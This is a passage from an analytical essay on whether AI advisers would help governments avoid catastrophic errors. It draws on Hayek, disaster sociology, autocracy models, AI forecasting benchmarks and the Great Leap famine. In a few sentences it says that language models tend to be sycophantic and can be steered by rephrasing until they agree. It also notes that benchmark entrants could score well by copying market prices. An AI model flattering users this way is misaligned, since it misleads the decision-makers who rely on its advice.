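Acemoglu would also worry about the authority that controlled an AI system, even if the system could do all the calculations. He cites the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, which he thinks happened because Stalin used good information to extract as much grain as possible. If so, the famine was not a sincere error, and better knowledge would not have prevented it. Acemoglu also stresses that Hayek cared most about adapting to change, and about knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics",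 which a language model trained on existing information would not have.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* develops this last point by distinguishing general scientific knowledge, which a single system could hold, from the knowledge people gain by working in a particular place. A bank manager may sense that something is wrong with a borrower without being able to say what she noticed. A recording of the meeting might not help, because whoever decides what to record may leave out what mattered. The essay acknowledges that the philosopher Michael Polanyi once gave driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, and that cars now drive themselves, but it argues that reading people is a different kind of task. One reader commented that predictions about what AI can't do "have not had a great decade", and it does seem risky to assume that AI won't learn to judge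 borrowers as the bank manager does.

The essay's better argument is that some knowledge doesn't exist until someone acts. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, went ahead anyway, and people wanted one once they had seen it. No amount of processing could have extracted that fact beforehand, because no database held it. An AI system might have made the same guess as Morita, but it would have remained a guess until somebody tried it. The essay also observes that an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital, whereas a society that dismantles its price system has made an irreversible bet for everyone.

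AI therefore weakens some of Hayek's claims much more than others. The limited capacity of a human office matters little if machines do the processing. Sending local knowledge to the centre becomes less difficult wherever sensors and records can capture it, though some difficulty remains. AI weakens least the claim that some of the necessary facts don't exist until people act. A large plan creates more of these facts because it changes how people behave. An AI adviser that had read every harvest report in a country could use agronomy to predict how a new sowing method would perform, but it would still have to guess how farmers would adapt to the method or evade it.

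None of this rules out central control. Another reader of the Cosmos Institute essay noted that the essay argues against total planning and is compatible with a society far more centralised than today's. A central office can also learn by trying a method in one district and leaving the others alone. Hayek's argument still counts against applying a plan everywhere at once because the calculations look good.

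## The view that institutions turn ordinary errors into catastrophes

Many sociologists and political scientists argue that wrong advice usually does little damage because somebody notices the error and somebody has the power to stop it. In their view, the harm becomes vast when an institution cannot find out that it is wrong, or finds out and cannot act. A ministry that tries a new sowing method in one district, for example, will learn nothing if the district's officials report a good harvest whatever happens. The main theories differ on what prevents institutions from discovering or correcting their errors.

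### Elections, newspapers and ignored warnings

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen explains why working democracies avoid famine. Governments can prevent famines cheaply, because a famine seldom affects more than a tenth of a country's people. Many victims starve because they have lost their income, so a government can save most of them by paying wages for public works. In a democracy, ministers learn from newspapers which districts are hungry, and voters punish those who do nothing. Sen contrasts independent India with China, which had neither a free press nor competitive elections when famine came around 1960. Sri Lanka's retreat from its 2021 fertiliser ban after farmers protested also seems to fit his theory.

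Critics point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. Sen's defenders can reply that those democracies were young and the death tolls comparatively small. A more serious objection is that his safeguards work only on harm that people can see. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, about as many extra people died in India every eight years as had died in China's famine. Those deaths made few headlines because they were spread out and had no obvious starting date.

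Barry Turner, a British sociologist, read 84 official British accident reports for *Man-made Disasters* (1978) to learn why institutions fail to use the warnings they do receive. He found that disasters usually follow a long incubation period, in which events that contradict the accepted view of what is dangerous accumulate for years and nobody connects them. In 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and houses in the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Heaps there had slipped before, and the local council had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. But the Board's engineers thought of mining hazards as underground hazards, and they had no policy for inspecting heaps. The official inquiry attributed the disaster to "ignorance, ineptitude and a failure in communications" rather than wickedness.

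Turner relied on inquiry reports, which are written with hindsight. Suppose a mining authority receives 1,000 safety complaints a year, and one of them correctly warns of a disaster. The inquiry would focus on that complaint, which managers would have had to pick out from all 1,000. Turner did not study organisations that ignored similar complaints and came to no harm, so his evidence shows that warnings existed but not how easily a competent manager could have recognised them. At Aberfan it should have been easy, because the heap was visible from the school.

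### Complex machines and shifting standards

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought some accidents would happen however well people listened. *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. He blamed the combination of complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot observe. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with no slack. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department may take months to reach another. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but when it stops the reason is usually plain. In a system with both features, operators do not have the time they need to work out what is happening.

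At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the cooling system, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do, and part of the core melted. Perrow argued that adding safety devices can make matters worse because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He wanted some technologies abandoned, including nuclear power. The free press and elections that Sen credits with preventing famines would do little good in an emergency that lasts a few hours.

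Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, disputed Perrow's leading example in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001). In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned his colleagues in writing that it could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. That is much closer to Turner's account than to Perrow's, and it suggests that few real disasters are unavoidable in Perrow's sense. Perrow's idea of coupling is still useful for thinking about AI. If a company replaces a clerk who takes a day over each order with an AI agent that takes a second, people no longer have that day in which they might have spotted a wrong order.

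In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's engineers and managers had together come to accept the danger that destroyed the space shuttle, over several years and by following the rules. Rubber seals closed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged them, but it did on the second flight, in 1981. Engineers investigated, found what looked like a comfortable margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. From then on they compared new damage with earlier damage instead of with the original design, so each slightly worse result looked close to normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the twenty-fifth shuttle flight, in January 1986, a seal failed and seven people died.

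Vaughan's account does not easily explain the night before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold weather, and their own managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. If everyone had come to see the damage as normal, nobody would have protested. Vaughan answers that the engineers could not prove from their data that cold was the cause, and that warnings without numbers carried little weight in NASA's culture. This is plausible, but pressure to keep to the schedule explains that night at least as well. Her account is more convincing on why NASA was still flying with those seals in 1986.

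### Why a ruler may prefer weak advisers

In all of these theories, the people in charge would have gained from hearing the truth, yet some leaders seem to arrange not to hear it. Egorov and Sonin (2026) offer a game-theoretic explanation in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper they first circulated in 2023. They call their explanation "degenerate autocracy" and intend it to cover both the Great Leap Forward and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

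The ruler in their model does not know whether her position is weak or strong. She needs a cautious policy if it is weak, but that policy would waste resources if it is strong, so she appoints an adviser to tell her which it is. An able adviser can see when she is about to fall. If he expects a reward from whoever replaces her, he can assure her that she is safe and let her choose the risky policy that brings her down.

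Suppose a ruler's position is weak half the time, a loyal adviser earns 1, and a traitor whose ruler survives loses 4. If an adviser judges that the ruler is weak, and his judgement is right 95 per cent of the time, he will betray her by lying if her rival's victory would bring him more than about 1.3. If his judgement is right only 60 per cent of the time, he will stay loyal unless the prize is above 4.3. Less able advisers are therefore more loyal, because they are less sure who will win.

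How much the ruler values loyalty depends on what will happen to her if she loses power. Executing a defeated rival makes a new challenge less likely for a while, but it also gives her a reputation for killing opponents, so whoever overthrows her will think it too dangerous to let her live. With her life at stake, she chooses a more loyal and less able adviser, which makes wrong decisions more likely. Her successor, having executed her, has the same reason to choose loyalty over ability.

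Rulers can avoid the spiral if they expect mercy. Losing power is then bearable, so they can spare their rivals and appoint able people. Egorov and Sonin point out that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held the office more than once. Repression is always possible too, because a ruler who expects to be killed anyway has no reason to hold back.

In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov says that people close to Putin "acted like yes-men" before the invasion. The weak adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model, however, usually reports what he believes rather than flattering the ruler, and he is often wrong. A frightened ruler in effect chooses an adviser who will make sincere errors. They argue that such advisers will also give bad advice on matters that involve no plot, such as farming or foreign wars, and they trace the historical disasters to that incompetence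 more than to treason.

The model shows how a spiral could happen, but not how often one does. Egorov and Sonin's examples are all decisions that ended badly, though the two accept that people could justify each one at the time. They also acknowledge that the United States, a functioning democracy, invaded Iraq in 2003 after badly underestimating what would follow. Sonin (2024), in *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War*, adds that no single model can really explain how a war began, and that the war in Ukraine also required Russia's imperial tradition.

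Repression also makes it harder for a ruler to learn what the public thinks. In December 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that his officials had assembled, and was visibly shocked when people jeered. He was executed four days later. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. Suppose a ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular, and a popular ruler always gets cheers. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler gets cheers only 10 per cent of the time, hearing cheers raises the chance that he is popular to 87 per cent. In a harsh regime, where fear makes people cheer an unpopular ruler 90 per cent of the time, hearing cheers raises it to only 43 per cent.

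A ruler can survive this ignorance. Gehlbach and colleagues find that a very repressive ruler can do so by calling out the security forces whether or not there is a threat, which costs him little because they are already on the payroll. A less repressive one can hold partly competitive elections, which reveal some of the discontent in a controlled way. A ruler who is secure despite being badly informed may feel no pressure to abandon a policy that is harming people.

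### Whether machine learning would return a ruler's own assumptions

Rulers who distrust both their advisers and cheering crowds might turn to machines. The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that this could leave such rulers worse informed. They were responding to the historian Yuval Harari, who had predicted that AI would turn the concentration of information in one place from a weakness of dictatorships into a strength.

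On this view, a government is a feedback system that adopts a policy, looks at the results and adjusts. Democracies get feedback from votes, newspapers and protests. Autocracies have to rely on petitions, secret opinion polls and official statistics, and the statistics become unreliable when officials' careers depend on them. China, for example, promoted local officials whose regions grew fast, and officials often manipulated the growth figures. An algorithm that learns from such figures will reproduce the distortion.

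AI can also make the distortion worse. If the police train software on past arrest records to find likely dissidents, it flags the groups they already distrust. The police then arrest more people from those groups, and the new arrests go into the next round of training as apparent confirmation. In an autocracy, unlike in a democracy, the people affected mostly can't protest with any chance of success, and the officials who could correct the software distrust the same groups. Software that deletes complaints does a different kind of damage, because the leadership could have learned from some of them that a policy was failing.

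The essay appeared a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and its term "machine learning" referred to systems that classify or predict from past data. Farrell (2023) called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* and reported a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social media site Weibo with a model that a Chinese company used to judge political sensitivity. Because people had censored themselves for years, the data contained little of what they might say in a crisis, which made the software much worse at recognising dissent. Adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

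Yang's result supports the first part of the argument, that censorship deprives the software of information it needs. It doesn't show that rulers then choose worse policies. It also suggests that a censoring government can partly make up for the loss with data from freer countries. One reader of Farrell's post replied that the Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 with reports from local officials and informants, and may not need especially good data about opinion. That seems right about the party's survival, but survival is a poor measure of how well a government's policies serve its people, since the party also survived the Great Leap famine.

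More recent work suggests that the problem has lasted. Carnegie Endowment (2026) still finds inherent limitations in China's AI censorship, under the heading "The Authoritarian Data Problem". It also reports that the tools have shifted censorship from deleting posts to suppressing them in advance, which would leave officials even fewer complaints to learn from. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* uses China's "zero COVID" policy as an example. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation. Economic strain was also growing, so the protests may not have been decisive, but the episode suggests that the leadership could still change course quickly once people protested in the streets.

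Farrell's later work has moved from dictatorships to the nature of the models. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which Farrell wrote with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, builds on that work and calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If so, it makes more sense to ask what a ministry does with a model's answers, a question that suits the institutional view, than to ask what the model wants.

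Democracies may not keep their advantage either. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes government as a similar loop of input, processing and feedback, and lists ways AI could damage it, including reinforcing existing beliefs, making different people's beliefs more alike, and giving authority to systems that nobody can audit. Governments might then learn less about their mistakes from elections and newspapers, even if both went on as before.

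There is also a case that AI would help with the fault that Egorov and Sonin describe. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* includes the argument that a government using machines for surveillance would depend less on people whose incentives differ from its own. An AI adviser would normally have nothing to gain from a change of ruler, so a frightened leader might not have to choose between loyalty and ability. The leader would still have to trust whoever built and maintained the system, and language models tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Local officials with careers to protect would also still supply the harvest figures, unless the government could measure the crops independently, for example by satellite.

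## The view that AI advisers would prevent such errors

Optimists about AI expect more than an adviser with no stake in who rules. In their view, an AI adviser has no career to protect and can read every harvest report, which busy officials never could. They also expect it to argue against a plan in a minute, for almost nothing, and leave a record that others can check later. Dan Schwarz, co-founder of the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, thinks that by 2030 today's decision-making will look like "complete Stone Age thinking", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Schwarz has a commercial interest in AI forecasting, but psychologists were comparing experts with mechanical methods decades before his company existed.

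### When a formula beats an expert

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will break parole. An expert can weigh the facts in his head, or a clerk can put them into a formula. William Grove and colleagues gathered 136 such comparisons from psychology and medicine for *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. They were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

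A formula has the advantage of giving the same fact the same weight every time, but it can fail in unusual cases. In Meehl's example, a formula that correctly predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema would still predict the trip when he has just broken his leg. Formulas also need many past cases with known outcomes. A parole board can fit one to the records of thousands of former prisoners, but a government planning to reorganise a country's farms has very few earlier attempts to learn from.

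The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing experts on politics and economics, collecting roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. A typical question, as Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same, while formal statistical models outperformed all the experts.

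How well the experts did depended on how they thought. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything, readily called events certain or impossible, and did worse than chance. The foxes, who drew on many sources and often said "however", did better than chance and sometimes beat the simple rule. Scott's high modernists sound much like hedgehogs.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues caution in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the experts in the original study had no reason to do their best, since they were anonymous and there was no public winner. From 2011 to 2013 an American intelligence agency ran a contest with more than 200 questions. The winning team trained volunteers, let them work together and combined their estimates statistically. It also put the top 2 per cent, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Its forecasters were about as free of overconfidence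 as weather forecasters, who get prompt feedback on every prediction. Planners' overconfidence may therefore be partly curable, even without AI, if someone scores their predictions.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Researchers usually score forecasts by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80 per cent to an event that occurs scores 0.04, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model it had then tested, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

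AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, which suit a machine that can look up a lot of past data. Others come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events. On the prediction-market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

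The human scores date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with human scores that have not been updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) makes a different criticism in *The copier line*. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for each market question, and by 11 August no entrant, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten that price. A system could therefore do well on these questions largely by repeating the market price.

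Contests in which AI and people forecast at the same time avoid both the frozen baseline and the risk of leaked answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* doubts earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters because the models were tested on questions already settled, so information about the answers could have leaked in. In spring 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten AI systems with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero means equal performance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team had scored −20.03. For a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the AI team gave the true outcome a probability nearly a fifth lower than the professionals did, while −1.25 means about 1 per cent lower. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals still beat every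 AI system.

On 5 September an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers, and all were resolved within about four months.

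These results are good evidence that an AI adviser can find and use a wide range of material. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. To answer one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. He also finds that such systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability, as people do.

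### Cheap dissent and an open record

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. A ministry that could afford to check only a plan's main target could now check every assumption behind it. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought, argues that people should speed up the development of AI tools for forecasting and negotiation instead of waiting for general progress in AI to provide them.

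Objections made on request may carry less weight than sincere ones, however. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that groups came up with more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. An official who knows that the AI will argue against any plan on request has some reason to discount its objections. A forecast that the AI would have given without being asked to object, backed by a known track record, should be harder to dismiss.

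Outsiders also need to be able to follow the advice. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, starts from a dilemma in American government. Agencies need experts to manage complicated technology, but judges, legislators and voters struggle to understand what the experts are doing. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during a 1984 case involving emissions rules, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts have coped by checking mainly whether agencies kept records and gave reasons, and less often whether the decisions were right. These procedures have become a burden. A recent revision to the fine-particle pollution limit took three years to change one number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments.

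Caputo thinks AI could make government more "scrutable", meaning outsiders can understand a decision and tell who is responsible for it. He presents this as roughly the inverse of Scott's concern, which was how officials make society readable to themselves. An AI tool could translate technical material for a court and identify the assumptions an agency's conclusion depends on. Citizens could use one to ask questions about a record too long for anyone to read.

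Federal agencies already report more than 3,600 uses of AI, so Caputo also wants rules for the AI they use. Each system would have a dossier recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and version. Some updates would count as changing the rule the system applies, so they would need a public process. Courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited its AI against set standards for quality, fairness and accuracy. Caputo suggests that better methods of checking AI might eventually let courts review the substance of decisions again, though he calls this part speculative.

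This reform would let a growers' association find the yield figure that a farm plan depended on and show that it was wrong. It would do less about an error common to the whole profession, because the auditors would probably make it too. It also requires courts that can overrule the government, which China did not have in 1958. Caputo himself is unsure whether political conditions will allow the reform even in the United States.

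One objection is that AI systems are themselves hard to inspect. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, replies that human reasoning is opaque too, and that people are skilled at hiding their real motives behind fine words. Zhang wants policymakers to compare AI with actual officials rather than with an ideal. That is the right comparison, but it has to be based on the work officials do, and forecasting contests cover only part of that work.

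### Predicting what a plan will do

A minister deciding on a plan needs to know what difference it would make. Replying to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist John Cochrane argued that this is a different task from forecasting what will happen next. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing the needle back up won't stop the rain. Cochrane thought hedgehogs, who reason from a few principles, might be better at predicting a policy's effects, because a few sound principles are more useful for that than a mass of correlations. But a hedgehog with an unsound principle is the kind of expert who plans a disaster.

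A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead a minister about a policy. Suppose drought strikes one year in five. The government launches a relief programme in 80 per cent of drought years and 10 per cent of normal years, and the programme always reduces the risk of famine:

| | Famine risk without programme | Famine risk with programme |
|---|---|---|
| Drought year | 30% | 20% |
| Normal year | 2% | 1% |

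Famine then occurs in about 14 per cent of the years with a programme and 3.5 per cent of the years without one, because most programmes begin after a drought has started. A minister who took these figures as advice would cancel a programme that saves lives, even though the forecaster had reported both correctly.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Staff expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. In principle, AI could get closer to the real effect by forecasting each combination of circumstances separately, as the table does for drought. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to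 forecast. But the method works only if it includes the circumstances that matter, and with a new kind of policy, it is possible that nobody knows what those are.

The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. This gives them a true answer to check against. But as with Dörner's simulated towns, success in the game may not carry over to a real country.

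It is even harder to test whether advisers can foresee slow effects. In the invented village with the new clinic, food ran short in year 13. An adviser asked each year whether there would be enough food the next year could correctly answer yes until year 12. All its answers would be right, but its only warning would come far too late. If someone had asked at the start about year 15, simple arithmetic would have revealed the problem. Contests score answers to questions that other people have chosen, but foreseeing a slow disaster depends largely on thinking of the right question. The AI company Mantic says its most advanced models can now write their own questions, though no contest has yet measured how well they choose them over a span of decades.

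Forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened before, which works badly when the past is a poor guide. According to Astral Codex Ten, both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Plans without precedent are hard to forecast for the same reason, but few plans are entirely new. Soviet collectivisation had already ended in famine in the 1930s, and an adviser that knew this could have warned Chinese planners in 1957 without predicting any particular harvest.

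An adviser can also help by recognising when it doesn't know, which is a reason to test a plan before imposing it everywhere. Gardner and Tetlock drew much the same lesson from their research on forecasting. They wrote that "only madmen take great leaps forward" and recommended local decisions and small experiments, as Hayek might have done.

### Advice that leaders do not want

Good advice from an AI doesn't help if the person in charge ignores it. During the Second World War the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young statistician, found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors. They replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward to Mao and lost his post. Challenger's managers also rejected the right advice.

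The economist Robin Hanson, another respondent to Gardner and Tetlock, had tried to sell companies a cheap method of forecasting their sales and deadlines. The companies usually accepted that it was accurate but still didn't want it. He suggests that a manager needs supporters more than forecasts, and that an accurate estimate can frighten supporters off. When a project fails, people look for someone to blame, so its manager would rather there were no record that respected colleagues had doubted it. The record that optimists count among AI's advantages therefore gives some leaders a reason not to use it. Hedge funds, which make money from being right, have been the quickest buyers of AI forecasts, according to one of Preseen's founders. Some governments are interested too, and Mantic has worked for Britain's.

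A leader who does consult an AI can rephrase the question until a sycophantic system agrees, or switch to another system. He can't frighten it as Mao could frighten Peng's colleagues, but he can keep its answers secret. In an open society, he can't stop a newspaper or an opposition party from paying a few dollars for an AI analysis of the same plan, and AI may do more good in their hands than in the leader's office. AI should also help when the people in charge want to be right but have missed what others already know. Doctors who told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts weren't trying to suppress the evidence against it, some of which had been published years before they changed their advice.

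## Did mistaken farming advice or political pressure cause the Great Leap famine?

Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap Forward in July 1959, when most of the famine's victims were still alive. Bad farming ideas had already helped to shrink the harvest. The state then kept taking grain as if the harvest had been good, and political pressure silenced many of the people who could have reported the shortfall.

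### The famine and its death toll

The government launched the Leap in 1958, hoping to overtake Britain's industrial output within 15 years. It completed the takeover of private farms, banned private stores of grain and fed villagers in communal kitchens. The 1958 harvest was about as large per person as the one before. Grain output then fell by 15 per cent in 1959 and another 16 per cent in 1960, according to *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001). Village stores ran out early in 1960, and the death rate peaked that spring. The first systematic response came that summer, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), when the government sent workers back to their villages and let families cook for themselves again. The government ended the famine in 1961 by releasing grain reserves and importing more grain.

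Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Demographers subtract the deaths they would expect in normal years from all the deaths in the famine years, and both figures are uncertain. Local officials left many deaths unregistered, especially those of infants, so researchers must decide how many to add. The assumed normal death rate matters just as much. China had about 650 million people, so raising it by one death per 1,000 a year lowers a three-year toll by about 2 million.

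*Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward?*, a sceptical article in Monthly Review, points out that the lowest figure, 16.5 million, matches official Chinese sources released after Mao's death. The historian Frank Dikötter reached 45 million in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010) by using party archives, which showed more deaths than published local records. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda objected that Dikötter's normal death rate, about 10 per 1,000, was implausibly low for so poor a country. Even 16.5 million would exceed the toll of any other twentieth-century famine.

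### Where the farming ideas came from

Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who dominated Soviet biology under Stalin, taught that plants of the same species don't compete with each other. If that were true, a farmer could sow a field several times as thickly and harvest several times as much. Mao included close planting in the eight rules for farming that he issued in 1958. The journalist Jasper Becker reports in *Hungry Ghosts* (1996) that southern farmers had normally planted about 1.5 million seedlings on 2.5 acres. Officials ordered at least four times that number in 1958 and at least eight times that number in 1959. Crowded seedlings shaded one another, and many died.

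Lysenko was only partly to blame. At a 1956 conference in Qingdao, the party had already allowed Chinese biologists to teach the genetics he rejected, so there were people who could have corrected him. Close planting was also believable, because planting somewhat more closely than usual can raise yields. Deep ploughing had a similar history. The Soviet farmer and agronomist Terenty Maltsev had loosened the soil deeper than usual so that roots could go further down, but Chinese officials had peasants dig more than a metre deep in places, which buried the fertile topsoil and used up weeks of labour.

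One honest trial would have exposed both mistakes within a season. But officials were competing to report record yields, and some moved ripe plants from several fields into one before visitors arrived. Peking Review (1958), an official English-language weekly, announced in October that China's experience had put "the last nail in the coffin" of the law of diminishing returns. Planners needed that law, under which each extra handful of seed on the same field eventually adds less to the harvest than the one before.

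The most distinguished expert to lend support was Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had returned from America in 1955 and was later the patron of Song Jian, whose population projections helped to justify the one-child policy. In June 1958 Qian published a short article estimating how much grain a field could yield if sunlight were the only limit. The business writer Wu Xiaobo (2009) quotes it along with a longer version from the magazine *Knowledge is Power*. Qian began with the sunlight that falls on a field in a year, worked out how much carbohydrate its energy could make, and then made a series of deductions. The table converts his figures into tonnes per hectare and repeats the calculation for a plant that captures 1 per cent of the light:

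| Step | Qian's assumption | With 1% captured |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight becomes plant matter | 7,050 | 7,050 |
| The plant captures one-sixth of it (or 1%) | 1,175 | 70.5 |
| Half of the plant is grain | 588 | 35.3 |
| Cloud takes away a quarter | 441 | 26.4 |
| The crop grows for two-thirds of the year | 294 | 17.6 |

Chinese farmers were then harvesting about 1.5 tonnes of grain per hectare. Nearly all of Qian's error is in the second step. Plant scientists now put the theoretical limit for crops like rice and wheat at about 4.6 per cent of the sunlight, and most fields do far worse. If crops use 1 per cent, his method gives a figure close to the best wheat yields on record. He also left out water, soil nutrients and disease, any of which can stop a crop growing long before it runs out of light. His two versions also disagree with each other. In the short article, he assumed that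 plants could turn only 1.8 per cent of the sunlight into grain. On the longer article's figures, that would yield about 127 tonnes per hectare, but he claimed more than 300.

Qian called one-sixth the most that plants could manage, but he also insisted that his estimate was not empty talk. Wu thinks the articles gave local officials scientific cover, because claimed yields rose from thousands of *jin* (half-kilograms) per *mu* (a fifteenth of a hectare) to tens of thousands after the articles appeared. But the boasting had already started. Four days before the short article came out, a collective farm in Henan claimed a wheat harvest equal to 26 tonnes per hectare. In July 1959 Mao named Qian's article among the things that had set people thinking wildly. By then he had reason to spread the blame, but the remark suggests that he had read the article and taken it seriously.

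The campaign against sparrows had a different origin. Farmers complained to Mao, correctly, that the birds ate their grain, and he added sparrows to a national list of pests to eliminate. Biologists objected that sparrows feed their young largely on insects. One of them, Zhu Xi, told Mao that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of sparrows in Prussia in 1744, suffered plagues of insects and had to import new birds. The farmers had the kind of local knowledge that Hayek valued, but it was incomplete, and scientists had the missing part. Mao went ahead, and people killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

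*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes 19.6 per cent of the national fall in crop yields, and nearly two million deaths, to the killing of sparrows. The researchers had no sparrow counts from the 1950s, so they used soil and climate to estimate where sparrows would have thrived, then compared harvests in 610 rural counties before and after the campaign began. For each standard deviation by which a county was better suited to sparrows, its rice output fell by an extra 5.3 per cent and its wheat output by an extra 8.7 per cent.

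Frank and colleagues had no records of insect numbers either, so they inferred the link through pests. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better in the same counties, and the researchers think farmers switched to them to escape the pests. They may have, but the increase came after 1960, when the government began to let families plant sweet potatoes for themselves, and the hungriest counties would have planted the most whether or not they had pests. The results for rice and wheat are more reassuring, because they hold up when the researchers allow for steel production and other features of the Leap.

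The backyard steel campaign owed little to expert advice. Mao wanted China's steel output to double in a year, and villagers built small furnaces and melted down their pots and tools, producing metal that was often useless. The work kept many villagers from bringing in the 1958 harvest, part of which rotted in the fields. The government also recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities that year.

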